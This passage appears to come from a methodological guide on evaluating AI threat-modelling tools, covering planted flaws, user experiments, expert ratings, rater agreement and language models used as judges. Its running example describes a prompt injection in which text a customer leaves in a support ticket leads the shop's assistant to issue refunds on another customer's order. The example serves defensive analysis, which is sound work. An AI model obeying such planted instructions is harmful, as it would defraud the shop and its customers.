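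Planted flaws have their own bias because the person who plants them decides what is tested. Santra and colleagues planted only leaks of secret data, and tracing such leaks is one of the main things they built ACaM to do. They modelled the flaws on publicly disclosed attacks, which makes the flaws more realistic but not necessarily typical. The test would be fairer if somebody outside the project chose and planted the flaws.

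The original agents also have flaws that nobody planted. When Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 unaltered agents, they reviewed all 123 of the most serious routes it reported and confirmed that each existed in the code. They could not count what it had missed, because there is no list of those agents' flaws. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents another program for auditing agents, acknowledges the same limit in its test on five agents, which can't establish how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

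Evaluators could instead use real flaws from public security advisories. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined advisories for open-source software that uses language models. Most of the defects were familiar ones, such as injection and faulty authentication. The advisories recorded the defect in the code but often omitted the route through the system that made it exploitable. For example, an advisory about the shop might report that the refund service fails to check order numbers, without mentioning that a support ticket can get the assistant to call that service. Evaluators would have to reconstruct that route before they could judge whether a tool had described it.

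### Threats that are on no list of flaws

Some threats don't depend on a flaw that anyone could plant or look up. Clerks from the shop's Christmas agency can write to the conversations used for training, and whether that access is dangerous depends on the contract and on how well the agency vets people. Customers can buy an expensive mixer for a party and return it on Monday, which loses the shop money even though the refund service works as designed. VulnBank can't have equivalents of these threats because it has no staff, suppliers or real customers. An evaluator could add such facts to the description of a practice application, but would then be testing whether the tool can use business context that somebody else has found and written down.

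The list of known vulnerabilities also omits attacks that nobody has seen yet, because the person who writes it can include only what they know about. None of AzureGoat's seven flaws involves a language model, so ThreMoLIA's 100% coverage there doesn't measure how well it finds prompt injection. If a tool had warned of a new kind of attack on AzureGoat, its coverage would not have increased.

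## Testing whether people do better with the tool

Expert baselines and lists of known flaws measure the threats a tool produces, but not what the shop's engineers would do with them. The engineers might read only half the list, believe the wrong entries, or have thought of the good ones without the tool. To find out whether a tool helps, an evaluator has to give it to some people and not to others, then compare their work.

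### Designing the comparison

The result depends a good deal on who takes part. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), from the French engineering school EURECOM, describes an experiment in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). The researchers recruited 24 experts and 24 novices and gave each person one task with a language model and one without. With the model, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts, while the experts gained little. If the researchers had tested only experts, they might have concluded that the model was nearly useless.

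Evaluators can have people either look for threats in an unfamiliar system (an open task) or sort a prepared list into real and bogus threats (a closed task). An open task is closer to real work but harder to score, because the reference list of threats is incomplete.

The meaning of any difference between the groups depends on what the comparison group has.

| What the comparison group has | What a better result with the tool would show |
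|---|---|
| Only the system description | The tool is better than no help |
| The tool's threat catalogue as a plain document | Automatic lookup is better than reading the catalogue |
| A general chatbot | The tool adds something to what many engineers already use |

Almost any tool should look good compared with a system description alone. The shop's engineers can already ask a chatbot, so comparing the tool with a chatbot would be more useful to them.

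Random assignment prevents the evaluator from giving the tool to the more capable people, but in a small group they may still get it by chance. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk in their penetration-testing experiment by pairing people with similar experience, mainly in testing and partly with language models. They then randomly chose which member of each pair got the coding agent.

Another option is a *crossover*, in which each person works both with and without the tool, as in the reverse-engineering experiment. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a plan for an experiment on repairing vulnerable code, has each participant make two repairs by hand and two with a language model. For each repair, some participants work by hand and others use the model. Crossovers need fewer people because they cancel out differences in ability, but they suit threat modelling less well. An engineer who learns about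 the ticket attack from the tool will look for it in the next system, even without the tool.

Scorers shouldn't know which participants had the tool, but the tool's stock phrases may reveal this unless somebody first rewrites all the entries in one style. *Helpful or Harmful?* avoids the problem by using hidden tests, which an open threat-modelling task doesn't have. These tests run once, when the participant submits, and catch repairs that only satisfy the visible tests.

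The evaluator should count the valid threats people kept, the invalid ones they kept, and the minutes they spent.

### How ThreatFinderAI turns a drawing into threats

A user of ThreatFinderAI begins by naming the most important asset and the security property it needs. For the shop, the asset could be customers' addresses and the property could be confidentiality. The user then draws the system in diagrams.net, a browser-based drawing program, using a library of 72 shapes. Each shape represents a kind of AI asset from ENISA's map, such as training data, and has a label that software can read.

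The program reads the labels from the drawing, lists the assets and looks them up in its threat catalogues. Von der Assen and colleagues built the catalogues from ENISA's map, the OWASP AI Exchange and ATLAS, and linked each threat to a category of asset and a stage in the life cycle of an AI system. If the shop's engineer marks the store of past conversations as training data, the program suggests data poisoning as a threat. The user filters the suggestions by asset, impact or stage and adds the relevant ones to the threat model. The program can then look up countermeasures and estimate the remaining losses. Its makers tried this out in a case study at a law firm.

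The tool can only suggest threats to parts of the system that someone has drawn in the diagram. Von der Assen and colleagues therefore advise users to include the collection of training data, even if a supplier handles it out of their sight.

In the experiment in *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023), the prototype looked up threats by category, and there were only six categories: data, models, artefacts, processes, environments and tools, and actors. The shop's order database and its past conversations are both data, so they would get the same threats. A shape's position in the drawing made no difference, so a user who placed one shape from each category and set no filters would see every threat in the catalogue. Sharif deliberately did not tell the participants this.

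### Seven users and a healthcare platform

The test system was a platform for collecting, anonymising and sharing clinical data and for training models on it. The four experts who wrote the baseline listed 44 threats, some of them in several parts of the platform. The seven participants received a finished diagram, a description of the platform, a video tutorial and written instructions. They chose the security properties they thought mattered, added asset shapes to the diagram, and uploaded it to get a list of threats.

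The table combines the results that Sharif reports. The last column is a usability score out of 100.

| Participant's degree | Asset categories used | Chose both confidentiality and integrity | Got all the experts' threats | Entries in the list | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 6 | Yes | Yes | 1,668 | 55 |
| Data science | 6 | Yes | Yes | 901 | 70 |
| Software systems | 6 | Yes | Yes | 296 | 85 |
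| Software systems | 6 | No | No | Not reported | 52.5 |
| Information systems | 3 | Yes | No | Not reported | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | 6 | Yes | Yes | 1,232 | 75 |
| Law | 5 | Yes | No | Not reported | 45 |

Four of the seven participants obtained all the relevant threats, and von der Assen and colleagues were surprised that a layperson, the pharmacist, was among them. But the prototype's catalogue of 96 threats included all those the experts had found, so participants could succeed without recognising a threat. Someone who accepted all 96 without reading them would have had perfect recall. The four who succeeded were the only participants who used all six categories and chose both confidentiality and integrity. The experiment measured whether people selected enough of the catalogue.

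The lists were also so long that, at a minute per entry, the shortest would take about five hours to read and the longest nearly 28. Sharif subtracts the experts' 44 threats from each total and calls the rest noise, which implies a precision of 15% for the shortest list and under 3% for the longest. Those figures are too low, because the same threats appear many times and the experts may have missed some valid ones. Even without the duplicates, a user would have to judge up to 96 threats. Sharif accepts that the false positives create too much work, and suggests dividing the six categories into smaller ones.

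The pharmacist's success is weaker evidence than it appears. The pharmacist and the lawyer both asked for help, and the pharmacist also read up on AI. Sharif left the pharmacist out of the comparison of list lengths because the result might have been a coincidence. The group also had some security knowledge. Sharif describes the software graduate with the 296-entry list as having professional experience in IT security, although von der Assen and colleagues write that no participant indicated any security knowledge. That graduate produced the shortest of the successful lists and gave the tool its highest usability score.

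Nobody worked without the tool, so the four successes can't be compared with anything. Seven other people given the 96 threats on paper might have done better, because they would have had no filters to set wrongly. The experts who wrote the baseline also judged the participants' threat models, knowing that everyone had used the tool, and there was no independent scorer. This probably mattered less than usual, since success depended mostly on categories and filters, but someone still had to decide whether the catalogue's wording covered each of the experts' threats.

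Four out of seven is 57%, but with so few people the true success rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. A group of seven would have at least four successes about one time in 40 if the true rate were 18%, and four or fewer about as often if it were 90%. With 57 successes among 100 people, the range would shrink to roughly 47% to 67%. These ranges assume a random sample of future users, but Sharif chose people for their varied backgrounds.

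Von der Assen and colleagues say the results underscore the advantage of AI knowledge, since both participants with practical AI experience succeeded. However, four of the seven participants succeeded overall, so even if experience made no difference, there would be a 29% chance that both experienced participants succeeded.

A study with a comparison group needs even more participants. Suppose half of all engineers would find the ticket attack unaided and 70% would find it with a tool. An evaluator would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

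The experiment still shows that people with little or no security training can get through the tool's steps, and where they struggle. Three participants didn't know how many shapes to place, and two had trouble finding the ones they had placed. The lawyer forgot the actor shapes and one software graduate left out confidentiality, so both missed relevant threats. A warning about unused categories and excluded properties might have prevented this. The catalogue also covered everything that four experts had compiled by hand, at least for this platform.

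### Reading the usability score

The participants also completed the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard questionnaire with ten statements. Five are favourable, such as "I thought ThreatFinder was easy to use", and five are unfavourable. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

score = 2.5 × (sum of [answer − 1] for favourable statements + sum of [5 − answer] for unfavourable ones)

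The result runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage. Somebody who answers 3 throughout scores 50.

ThreatFinderAI averaged 62.1 on the System Usability Scale. The usual benchmark is 68, the average that the usability researcher Jeff Sauro found across about 500 studies. On the grading scale that Sauro and James Lewis derived from such data, 62.1 is near the top of the D range, and about two thirds of products score higher. Sharif also gives it a D, while von der Assen and colleagues call it acceptable. With only seven scores, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 49 to 76, so the tool could be well below the benchmark or somewhat above it.

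Sharif argues that the effective average should be higher, because some participants gave inconsistent answers or lacked the right background. Leaving out the lawyer raises the average to 65, but leaving out the most satisfied participant instead would lower it to 58, so an evaluator who decides whom to exclude after seeing the scores can move it either way. If lawyers aren't among the intended users, the evaluator should exclude them before the experiment.

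Each of the four participants who obtained the relevant threats gave the tool a higher usability score than any of the three who didn't. That would happen by chance only one time in 35, so people who find the tool hard to use may also be more likely to set it up wrongly. But none of the ten statements in the System Usability Scale (SUS) is about whether the threats are correct, and a user can find the tool easy to use but never get through the 900 entries it returns. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Usability of Microsoft Threat Modelling Tool* sensibly measures the two separately, using SUS for usability and formulas from an international standard for effectiveness.

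### Sorting real threats from bogus ones

Mbaka and Tuma tested whether a language model or a data flow diagram helps people validate lists of threats like these. In their 2024 pilot, 41 master's students judged 20 threats, half of them bogus. Ten were about updating a GitHub repository, and the other ten were about deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many computers.

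Bogus threats are hard to write. If they are absurd, everybody rejects them and the test measures nothing. If they depend on a fact the participants don't have, a careful person may accept them for good reasons. For the shop, the changed bank account would make a good bogus threat only if the system description given to participants includes the rule that refunds go to the original card. In the pilot, two of the researchers wrote the threats and two others checked the answers. Even so, Mbaka's (2025) slides on this line of research, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, list bias in the researchers' own materials as a limitation.

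After four and a half hours of training, the students were randomly assigned to one of four groups. All the groups got a written description of each task. One also got a DFD, another could consult GPT-3.5, and another had both. Students with GPT-3.5 got the text of each threat to paste in, and they asked for advice in their own words.

The precision and accuracy figures in this table are calculated from the group averages. Accuracy is the share of the 20 threats that a group judged correctly, either by accepting a real one or by rejecting a bogus one.

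| Extra material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% | 71.5% |
| DFD | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% | 73.5% |
| DFD and GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% | 53.5% |

Averaged across the groups, students with the model accepted about two more real threats than those without it, and nearly three more bogus ones. The advice seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept threats, rather than better at telling real ones from bogus ones. Someone who accepted every threat would score 50% on both precision and accuracy, and the students with both kinds of material did barely better than that. Those with no extra material accepted the fewest bogus threats and were almost as accurate as the best group.

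Mbaka and Tuma observed that every student with access to the model took the first advice it gave. Of the 21 students, ten were new to security and nine had only attended some lectures. The experiment's rules may also have contributed. Students had to write a short justification for each threat they accepted but not for those they rejected. A language model makes justifications easy to write, which removes one reason to reject a threat.

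The pilot's evidence about diagrams is ambiguous. Students without a DFD accepted more of the real threats (p = 0.048, just under the 5% threshold the researchers had set), but the researchers describe the difference as not major. They compared several measures, so one borderline result could easily be chance. The ranking in the table is also uncertain because each group had only about ten students.

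The value of the model's advice also depends on how many of the listed threats are real. Suppose each group reviewed a list of 100 threats and accepted real and bogus ones at the same rates as before.

| Real threats in a list of 100 | Judged correctly with GPT-3.5 | Judged correctly with no extra material |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 70 |
| 50 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| 80 | 86 | 73 |

Students who readily accept threats do well when most of the threats listed are real and badly when most are bogus. A tool that produces many bogus threats would therefore be a poor match for an adviser like GPT-3.5. The shop should also consider the consequences of each kind of mistake, because wrongly accepting a threat may waste an engineer's afternoon, while wrongly rejecting the ticket attack could cost £30,000.

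### Showing that something makes no difference

Mbaka and Tuma published their plan for the main experiment before collecting the data, which limits how far researchers can adjust an analysis to suit the results. They planned to test whether some extra material is better than none, and whether the model and a DFD together are better than the model alone. According to "Less is more", Mbaka's slides on the finished study, the answer to both questions was no. The slides don't give the size of the differences or the number of participants, so readers can't tell how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

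*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the diagrams separately with 98 students in two countries, who again sorted real threats from fabricated ones. The study also used sequence diagrams, which show the messages between parts of a system in the order they are sent. Giving students a DFD as well as a sequence diagram did not significantly affect how well they validated the threats.

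That result alone can't show that DFDs make no difference, so the STRIDE replication also tested for equivalence. In *equivalence testing*, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, δ, and then tests whether the true difference lies between −δ and +δ. Suppose the shop decides that a difference of less than one correct threat in ten doesn't matter. The table shows four possible results of an experiment with and without a tool.

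| Average gain with the tool | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 threats | −0.5 to 0.9 | Equivalent |
| 0.2 threats | −1.8 to 2.2 | Inconclusive |
| 0.6 threats | 0.3 to 0.9 | The tool helps, but too little to matter |
| 2.0 threats | 1.2 to 2.8 | The tool helps |

Neither of the top two rows would show a significant difference in an ordinary significance test, but only one of them is good evidence that the tool makes no practical difference.

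Mbaka and Tuma planned such a test for how useful people thought the two kinds of material were. The ratings run from 1 to 5, so they chose the Mann–Whitney U test (MWU), which compares the order of two sets of answers rather than their averages. If *A* is the set of ratings for the DFD and *B* the set for the model, the test has two parts:

p_low = MWU({x − δ for each x in A}, B, "less")

p_up = MWU(B, {x + δ for each x in A}, "less")

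The first test lowers every DFD rating by δ and checks whether the lowered ratings fall below the model's. If they do, any advantage of the DFD is smaller than δ. The second test raises the DFD ratings by δ and checks whether the model's ratings fall below them, which would mean that any advantage of the model is also smaller than δ. The ratings count as equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05. The researcher has to fix δ before seeing the data, because almost any two sets of ratings would count as equivalent if δ were large enough.

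According to Mbaka's slides, the 98-student study found that students performed equivalently with and without the DFD. That is a stronger claim than the abstract's "no significant impact" or the main experiment's finding that extra material was not better than none. The main experiment's equivalence result concerned opinions, with people rating the DFD and the model as equally useful.

Drawing a DFD can still help a team find threats, since the team may notice a missing trust boundary as they draw. But if the shop's engineers only need to check a tool's suggestions, a paragraph explaining where refunds can go may help them as much as another diagram.

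### Feeling helped and being helped

In the 98-student study, participants thought DFDs were more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, but the DFDs made no measurable difference to their performance. This is the gap between *perceived usefulness*, how useful people say a tool is, and *actual usefulness*, a measured improvement in what they produce. Similarly, in the pilot, ten of the 21 students with GPT-3.5 agreed that it was useful for the GitHub threats and 14 for the Kubernetes ones, although students with the model had accepted more bogus threats.

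People in these experiments have little chance to notice such mistakes. A student who accepts a bogus threat on the model's advice gets a convincing explanation and never learns that the threat wasn't real. The same can happen at work, where a team that spends a day preventing an impossible attack may take the absence of that attack as evidence that the defence worked.

Good writing may make a bogus threat more convincing. Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful threat description should be actionable (it identifies the design flaw and proposes a countermeasure), motivated (it explains why the threat matters) and specific to the system. These are sensible standards, but a bogus threat can meet all of them. For example, the description of the changed bank account names a component of the shop, has an obvious financial impact and suggests a countermeasure, yet the attacker gets nothing.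 Mbaka's slides report that participants found some of the text, such as the threat descriptions, more useful than other material, but that doesn't show that the text improved their judgement.

Some survey questions ask people to estimate an effect that only a comparison group could measure. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had developers rate the statement "The method surfaced threats we would likely have missed otherwise". A developer who has just read about a threat can't easily tell whether they would have thought of it, because many ideas seem obvious afterwards. To find out, the evaluator would have to ask similar developers to list threats before they see the report.

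Perceived usefulness still matters, because engineers will probably stop using an accurate tool if they consider it a waste of time. Users' opinions can also reveal practical problems, such as a diagram editor they dislike. But a vendor's survey of satisfied customers can't replace a test of how well they identify threats with the tool.

### Experiments with newer models

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, so the pilot's error rates are a poor guide to the models teams use now. Current models may reject many of the bogus threats that GPT-3.5 accepted. If a model were right 95% of the time, students who accepted its first advice would be about 95% accurate. Checking independently could lower their scores if it led them to overrule good advice.

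More recent experiments on other security tasks have mixed results. The coding agent helped Yu and colleagues' penetration testers a great deal. *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reports an experiment at the University of Ljubljana in which 12 postgraduates could use any language model and 11 could use none. They worked on site so that the researchers could control access to the models. The students rated security features on scales such as technical complexity and likelihood of abuse, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and similar ratings don't show that either group's ratings were right.

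The difference in tasks probably explains part of the contrast, since a penetration tester can try a suggestion on the network, while people rating a feature have no similar way to check one.

There seems to be no published controlled experiment in which people find or validate threats with a model from 2026. Repeating the pilot would take fairly little work, because the students' task is short and the answers already exist. However, a current model could reject the bogus GitHub threat from memory, since GitHub's public documentation covers its branch protection rules. A new test could depend on facts that aren't public, such as where the shop's refunds go. The evaluator could include these facts in the system description for only half of the participants, then see whether the others accept the model's advice or ask what is missing.

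## Asking experts whether the output makes sense

Experts need days to write a reference threat model, and an experiment with a comparison group needs dozens of participants. An evaluator with less time can show a tool's list to people who know the system and ask them about each threat. This needs no reference list, so nobody has to decide whether two descriptions of a threat match. If a tool lists 30 threats to the shop's assistant and three experts spend two minutes on each, they spend three hours in total.

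The answers give an estimate of the tool's precision. They give no estimate of recall, because the experts see only what the tool listed.

### Eight banking systems

JPMorgan Chase evaluated its own tool, Auspex, this way in March 2025. The tool's prompts contain working knowledge from the bank's threat modellers. One set of prompts turns an architecture diagram into a written description. Another generates threats and assigns each to STRIDE categories and to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

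Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) ran the Auspex tool with GPT-4 Turbo on eight real banking systems. An expert had already threat-modelled each system by hand, but the bank's experts followed no common standard, so the researchers couldn't use those threat models as a reference. Auspex listed 28 to 35 threats per system, 246 in all, and each expert rated the threats for the system they had modelled.

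The experts used a five-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that each threat was realistic. They also said whether it was a false positive, meaning it was not an actual threat or was impossible.

| | Not realistic | Neutral | Realistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 66 | 3 | 16 | 85 |
| Not a false positive | 7 | 28 | 126 | 161 |
| Total | 73 | 31 | 142 | 246 |

The experts rated 142 threats (58%) as realistic and 85 (35%) as false positives. Auspex's precision is therefore 58% if every realistic threat counts as valid, 65% if every threat not labelled a false positive counts, and 51% if a threat must meet both conditions.

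Experts called 16 threats both realistic and false. Both judgments can be correct, because a threat can be realistic for systems of that kind but impossible in this one. The changed bank account is an example, since the shop sends refunds only to the original card.

Only one expert rated each system, so nobody can measure agreement between experts or tell whether a low rating reflects poor threats or a strict expert. Six of the eight experts found the threats mostly realistic. The main exception rated a platform rather than a single application, which Crossman and colleagues suggest was outside the tool's usual scope. That may explain the rating, but the explanation would be more convincing if a second expert had rated the same platform.

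The experts were also volunteers at the bank that built the tool, and they knew they were rating its output. The evaluation included no human-written threats, so there is no baseline for the 58%. Auspex did almost as well as a colleague if the same experts would have called 60% of the colleague's threats realistic, but much worse if they would have said 90%.

### Seven experts who changed nothing

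The experts could also correct the category labels. The expert on the first system changed 23% of the yes-or-no STRIDE labels and 3% of those for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other seven experts changed none of their labels, which included more than 1,200 STRIDE labels (six for each of at least 211 threats).

Crossman and colleagues conclude that the experts felt no need to change the categories. The labels may well have been good, but perfect agreement would be surprising because many threats fit more than one category. The experts had also called at least 50 of the threats whose labels they left unchanged false positives, so they had little reason to correct the categories of those threats. Deference, or a wish to get through the list, probably explains part of the result.

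An evaluator could test this by changing one label in ten to something plainly wrong before the experts see the list. If the experts leave most of these errors uncorrected, their failure to object to the other labels isn't evidence that those labels are accurate. Asking the experts to assign categories before they see the tool's would take longer but give a clearer answer.

### What to ask about each threat

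The first question for raters is whether the attack could happen to this system. Useful answers are "yes", "no", "an existing control stops it" and "I can't tell from what I know". Raters should also note which fact decided their answer, such as the rule about the original card, so that a colleague can check it.

A tool can describe a real threat in a way that helps no one. For a face recognition system, ChatGPT suggested that attackers might try one stored face pattern after another, and recommended limiting the number of attempts. Verreydt and colleagues give this as an example of "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge". They say a useful description is actionable, motivated and specific to the system. These criteria would help a rater separate such entries from better ones. Here are a poor and a good description of the ticket attack.

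| | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Attackers may use prompt injection to manipulate the assistant. Validate all inputs." | "A customer can put an instruction to the assistant in a support ticket. Clerks close tickets without removing the customer's text, so the chat application may retrieve it later while answering someone else. The model could then request a refund on the first customer's order. Anyone can open a ticket, and refunds of up to £50 need no approval. The refund service should check that the order belongs to the person in the chat." |
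| Actionable? | No. It points to no flaw in the design, and "validate all inputs" is little help when the input is ordinary English. | Yes. It identifies the unedited tickets and the missing check, and it proposes the check. |
| Motivated? | No. It gives no reason to act. | Yes. It explains how easy the attack is and what the shop could lose. |
| Specific? | No. It would fit any assistant. | Yes. It would make no sense for a company without tickets or refunds. |

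An expert asked only whether prompt injection is realistic would answer yes to both. The three marks work best as separate yes-or-no questions, because an overall score from 1 to 5 leaves each rater to decide what quality means. These questions also have to come after the one about whether the attack could happen, because a bogus threat can have all three marks.

Some evidence suggests that readers want specific descriptions. In *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, Wäspi (2025) extended ThreatFinderAI with language models. Six models each described one threat to a health-prediction service and one to a bank's anomaly detector. A security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist rated the results from 1 to 5.

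The average scores ran from 2.1 to 4.1. The raters liked the top-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, because it used the diagram's terms and pointed to particular components. The model in last place described a threat that didn't apply to the system. Another model scored 2.4 after stating that the trust boundary was compromised without explaining what that meant. The ranking means little because the test covered only two threats, but the raters' reasons are informative.

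### Hiding who wrote what

To find out whether 58% is a good result, an evaluator needs to mix in threats that people wrote for the same system, hide where each threat came from, and have at least three raters judge every threat. The raters should work separately and see the threats in random order.

In *LLM-based Privacy Specification and Data Flow Diagram Derivation for Privacy Analysis*, a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Gehrig (2026) followed most of this procedure. Participants rated data flow diagrams and privacy labels (notes on, for example, whether a person has consented to the use of their data) rather than threats. Twenty people each drew a diagram of an online bookshop from written requirements, and a program using GPT-5.3-Codex drew four. Twelve of the 20 people then each rated two human-made and two machine-made diagrams without knowing which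 were which. They could not rate their own diagram or change an earlier rating.

On a scale of 1 to 5, the human-made diagrams averaged 4.0 for completeness and 3.6 for correctness, while the machine-made ones averaged 2.5 and 2.9. But the comparison is lopsided, because the raters spread 24 ratings over 15 human-made diagrams, so each got one or two, while each of the four machine-made diagrams got six. Someone evaluating threats can avoid this by including as many human-written threats as generated ones.

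Hiding the origin didn't entirely work either, as one rater commented that a diagram was "definitely AI". Rewriting all the threats in one style would help here too, and the evaluator can ask the raters at the end to guess each threat's origin. If they guess right far more often than chance, their opinion of AI may have affected the ratings.

All the KIT raters had already drawn their own diagram of the bookshop. Gehrig warns that they may have preferred diagrams resembling their own, which would favour the human-made ones if people tend to draw similar diagrams. This is a form of *anchoring*, in which an earlier answer biases later judgements towards it. The Auspex experts had also each threat-modelled the system by hand beforehand, and may have doubted a sound threat because they hadn't thought of it.

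Anchoring is hard to avoid completely, because anyone who knows a system well has opinions about what could go wrong with it. At the shop, the panel could include an engineer who maintains the refund service but has never threat-modelled it. If that engineer accepts many threats that the people who wrote the earlier threat model reject, the evaluator should look at those threats again.

### Measuring agreement between raters

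Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who both judge every item. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but it allows any number of raters and doesn't require each of them to judge every item.

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is how often two answers about the same threat differ. The expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from all the answers would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance.

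Suppose two experts judge ten threats from each of two tools.

| | Both say real | Both say bogus | They differ | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 52.6% | 0.62 |
| Second tool | 8 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 18.9% | −0.06 |

The experts agreed on eight threats out of ten for both tools, so the observed disagreement is 0.2 each time. For the first tool, the bag holds ten "real" answers and ten "bogus" ones. The chance of drawing two different answers is 2 × (10/20) × (10/19), or 52.6%, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526 = 0.62. For the second tool, the bag holds 18 "real" answers and two "bogus" ones. The chance falls to 2 × (18/20) × (2/19), or 18.9%, so alpha is slightly negative, at 1 − 0.2/0.189 = −0.06.

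When nearly every answer is the same, raters would agree most of the time by chance, so Krippendorff's alpha can be low even if they agree on almost everything. This is called the *prevalence paradox*. A low alpha for a very good or very bad tool therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless, and the evaluator should publish the percentage of agreement beside it. Krippendorff's usual thresholds are 0.8 for reliable ratings and 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

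For ratings from 1 to 5, alpha can count large differences more heavily. In the version Gehrig used, a disagreement between 2 and 5 counts nine times as much as one between 4 and 5. Alpha for the machine-made diagrams was 0.065 for completeness and 0.097 for correctness. In a second study, with six raters, it was −0.11 and 0.002 for privacy labels. Yet the diagram raters' average confidence was 4.4 out of 5, so one expert's confidence is evidently weak evidence that another expert would agree.

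These values may understate how well the raters agreed. Gehrig could calculate alpha for only four diagrams, all from the same program, and raters find it harder to agree on how to rank similar items. But the ratings themselves also varied widely. On a five-point scale, completeness ratings for the best machine-made diagram averaged 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from 1.7 to 4.7.

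Gehrig suggests that the raters lacked a common standard. Several diagrams can fit the same requirements, and the raters had no scoring guide that defined "complete". Threats should be somewhat easier to judge, because facts about the shop can settle whether a customer could carry out an attack. Still, an evaluator shouldn't expect high agreement. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026), trained people answered a similar question, whether 428 criticisms of software diagrams were valid. Two people gave the same answer 65% of the time, and alpha was 0.32.

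Delcourt and colleagues had another person settle the disputes, which is reasonable as long as the evaluator measures agreement first. The notes on the deciding facts make this quicker. If one rater knew about the payment provider's rule and another didn't, a phone call settles the dispute. Disputes about importance are harder to settle. Wäspi's four participants each chose the four most relevant threats to the health-prediction service from the same list. Between them they chose nine different threats, and only one appeared in all four selections. An average would hide that disagreement, so the evaluator should report the individual choices.

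### Language models as raters

Many evaluators now have a language model do the rating, which is cheaper and avoids fatigue. *ThreatForest* produced about 12 threats and 240 attack steps for each of seven test applications, or roughly 1,700 steps in total. Reading them once, at a minute per step, would take one person about 28 hours. A panel of language models scored everything instead, and a further check by a model could lower the scores but not raise them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threats, attack trees and countermeasures scored between 0.63 and 0.68.

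The models on the panel agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.78) when judging whether an attack step matched a catalogued technique. This shows that the ratings are repeatable, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the scores that the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and two security experts gave to 192 answers about web attacks. The model's total score was within one point of the experts' average 94% of the time, but most answers earned similar scores, so close agreement was easy to reach. Weighted kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.18 to 0.35.

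| What they rated | Kappa between the two experts | Kappa between the model and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer identified the attack's intent | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sensitivity to context | 0.41 | 0.18 |

On the completeness of the reasoning, the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. A low figure there is weak evidence against the model, because the experts had no stable opinion for it to match. On intent, the experts did agree with each other, and the model agreed with them much less. An evaluator who reports only the agreement between the model and the experts can't tell these two cases apart.

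Models can also be consistently too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated the risk in 18 security scenarios 1.66 points lower than human experts, on a scale of 0 to 10. If every rating were lower by the same amount, the order of the threats wouldn't change. But if the shop acted only on threats rated above 6, a threat that experts rate at 7 would get about 5.3 from the models, and the shop wouldn't deal with it.

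Researchers have also found that models may prefer whichever answer comes first, longer answers, or answers from their own family of models. The evidence on length is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 models, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds a preference for longer answers in most of the models it tested and for shorter ones in Claude Sonnet 4. The studies measured length preference differently, and both used general questions rather than threats. A preference for longer answers would matter a good deal in threat modelling, since language models can pad a threat description indefinitely.

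Newer models seem to be better raters. In *Reliability without Validity*, kappa rises from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4. An evaluator should still choose a rater from a different family than the model that wrote the threats, and test it on the kind of text it will rate.

### Planting defects to test a rater

One such test, *mutation testing*, needs few extra experts. Software engineers use it to check their tests by putting small errors into a program and counting how many the tests catch. Delcourt and colleagues used it on language models that review class diagrams, which show the things a program deals with and how they relate. Nobody seems to have published the same test for threat descriptions.

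They took 50 diagrams with written descriptions and made 547 faulty copies, each with one change. Three models, each tested with two prompts, then listed the problems they found. The models reported the planted fault 82% of the time. They detected 96% to 98% of additions from an unrelated subject, but only 62% to 73% of the faults where something had been removed from the diagram.

A model can do well on this test by criticising everything. GPT-5-mini caught 86.6% of the planted faults and GPT-5.3-Codex caught 87.1%. But when people checked the two models' criticisms of unaltered diagrams, 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's were valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. The test therefore has to include copies with no faults.

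To adapt it to threats, an evaluator could alter descriptions that experts have rated highly and see whether the model's score falls when it should. These changes to the good description of the ticket attack would test different things.

| Change | What the rating should do |
|---|---|
| The attack now uses the assistant's email tool, which the shop doesn't have | Fall on whether the attack could happen |
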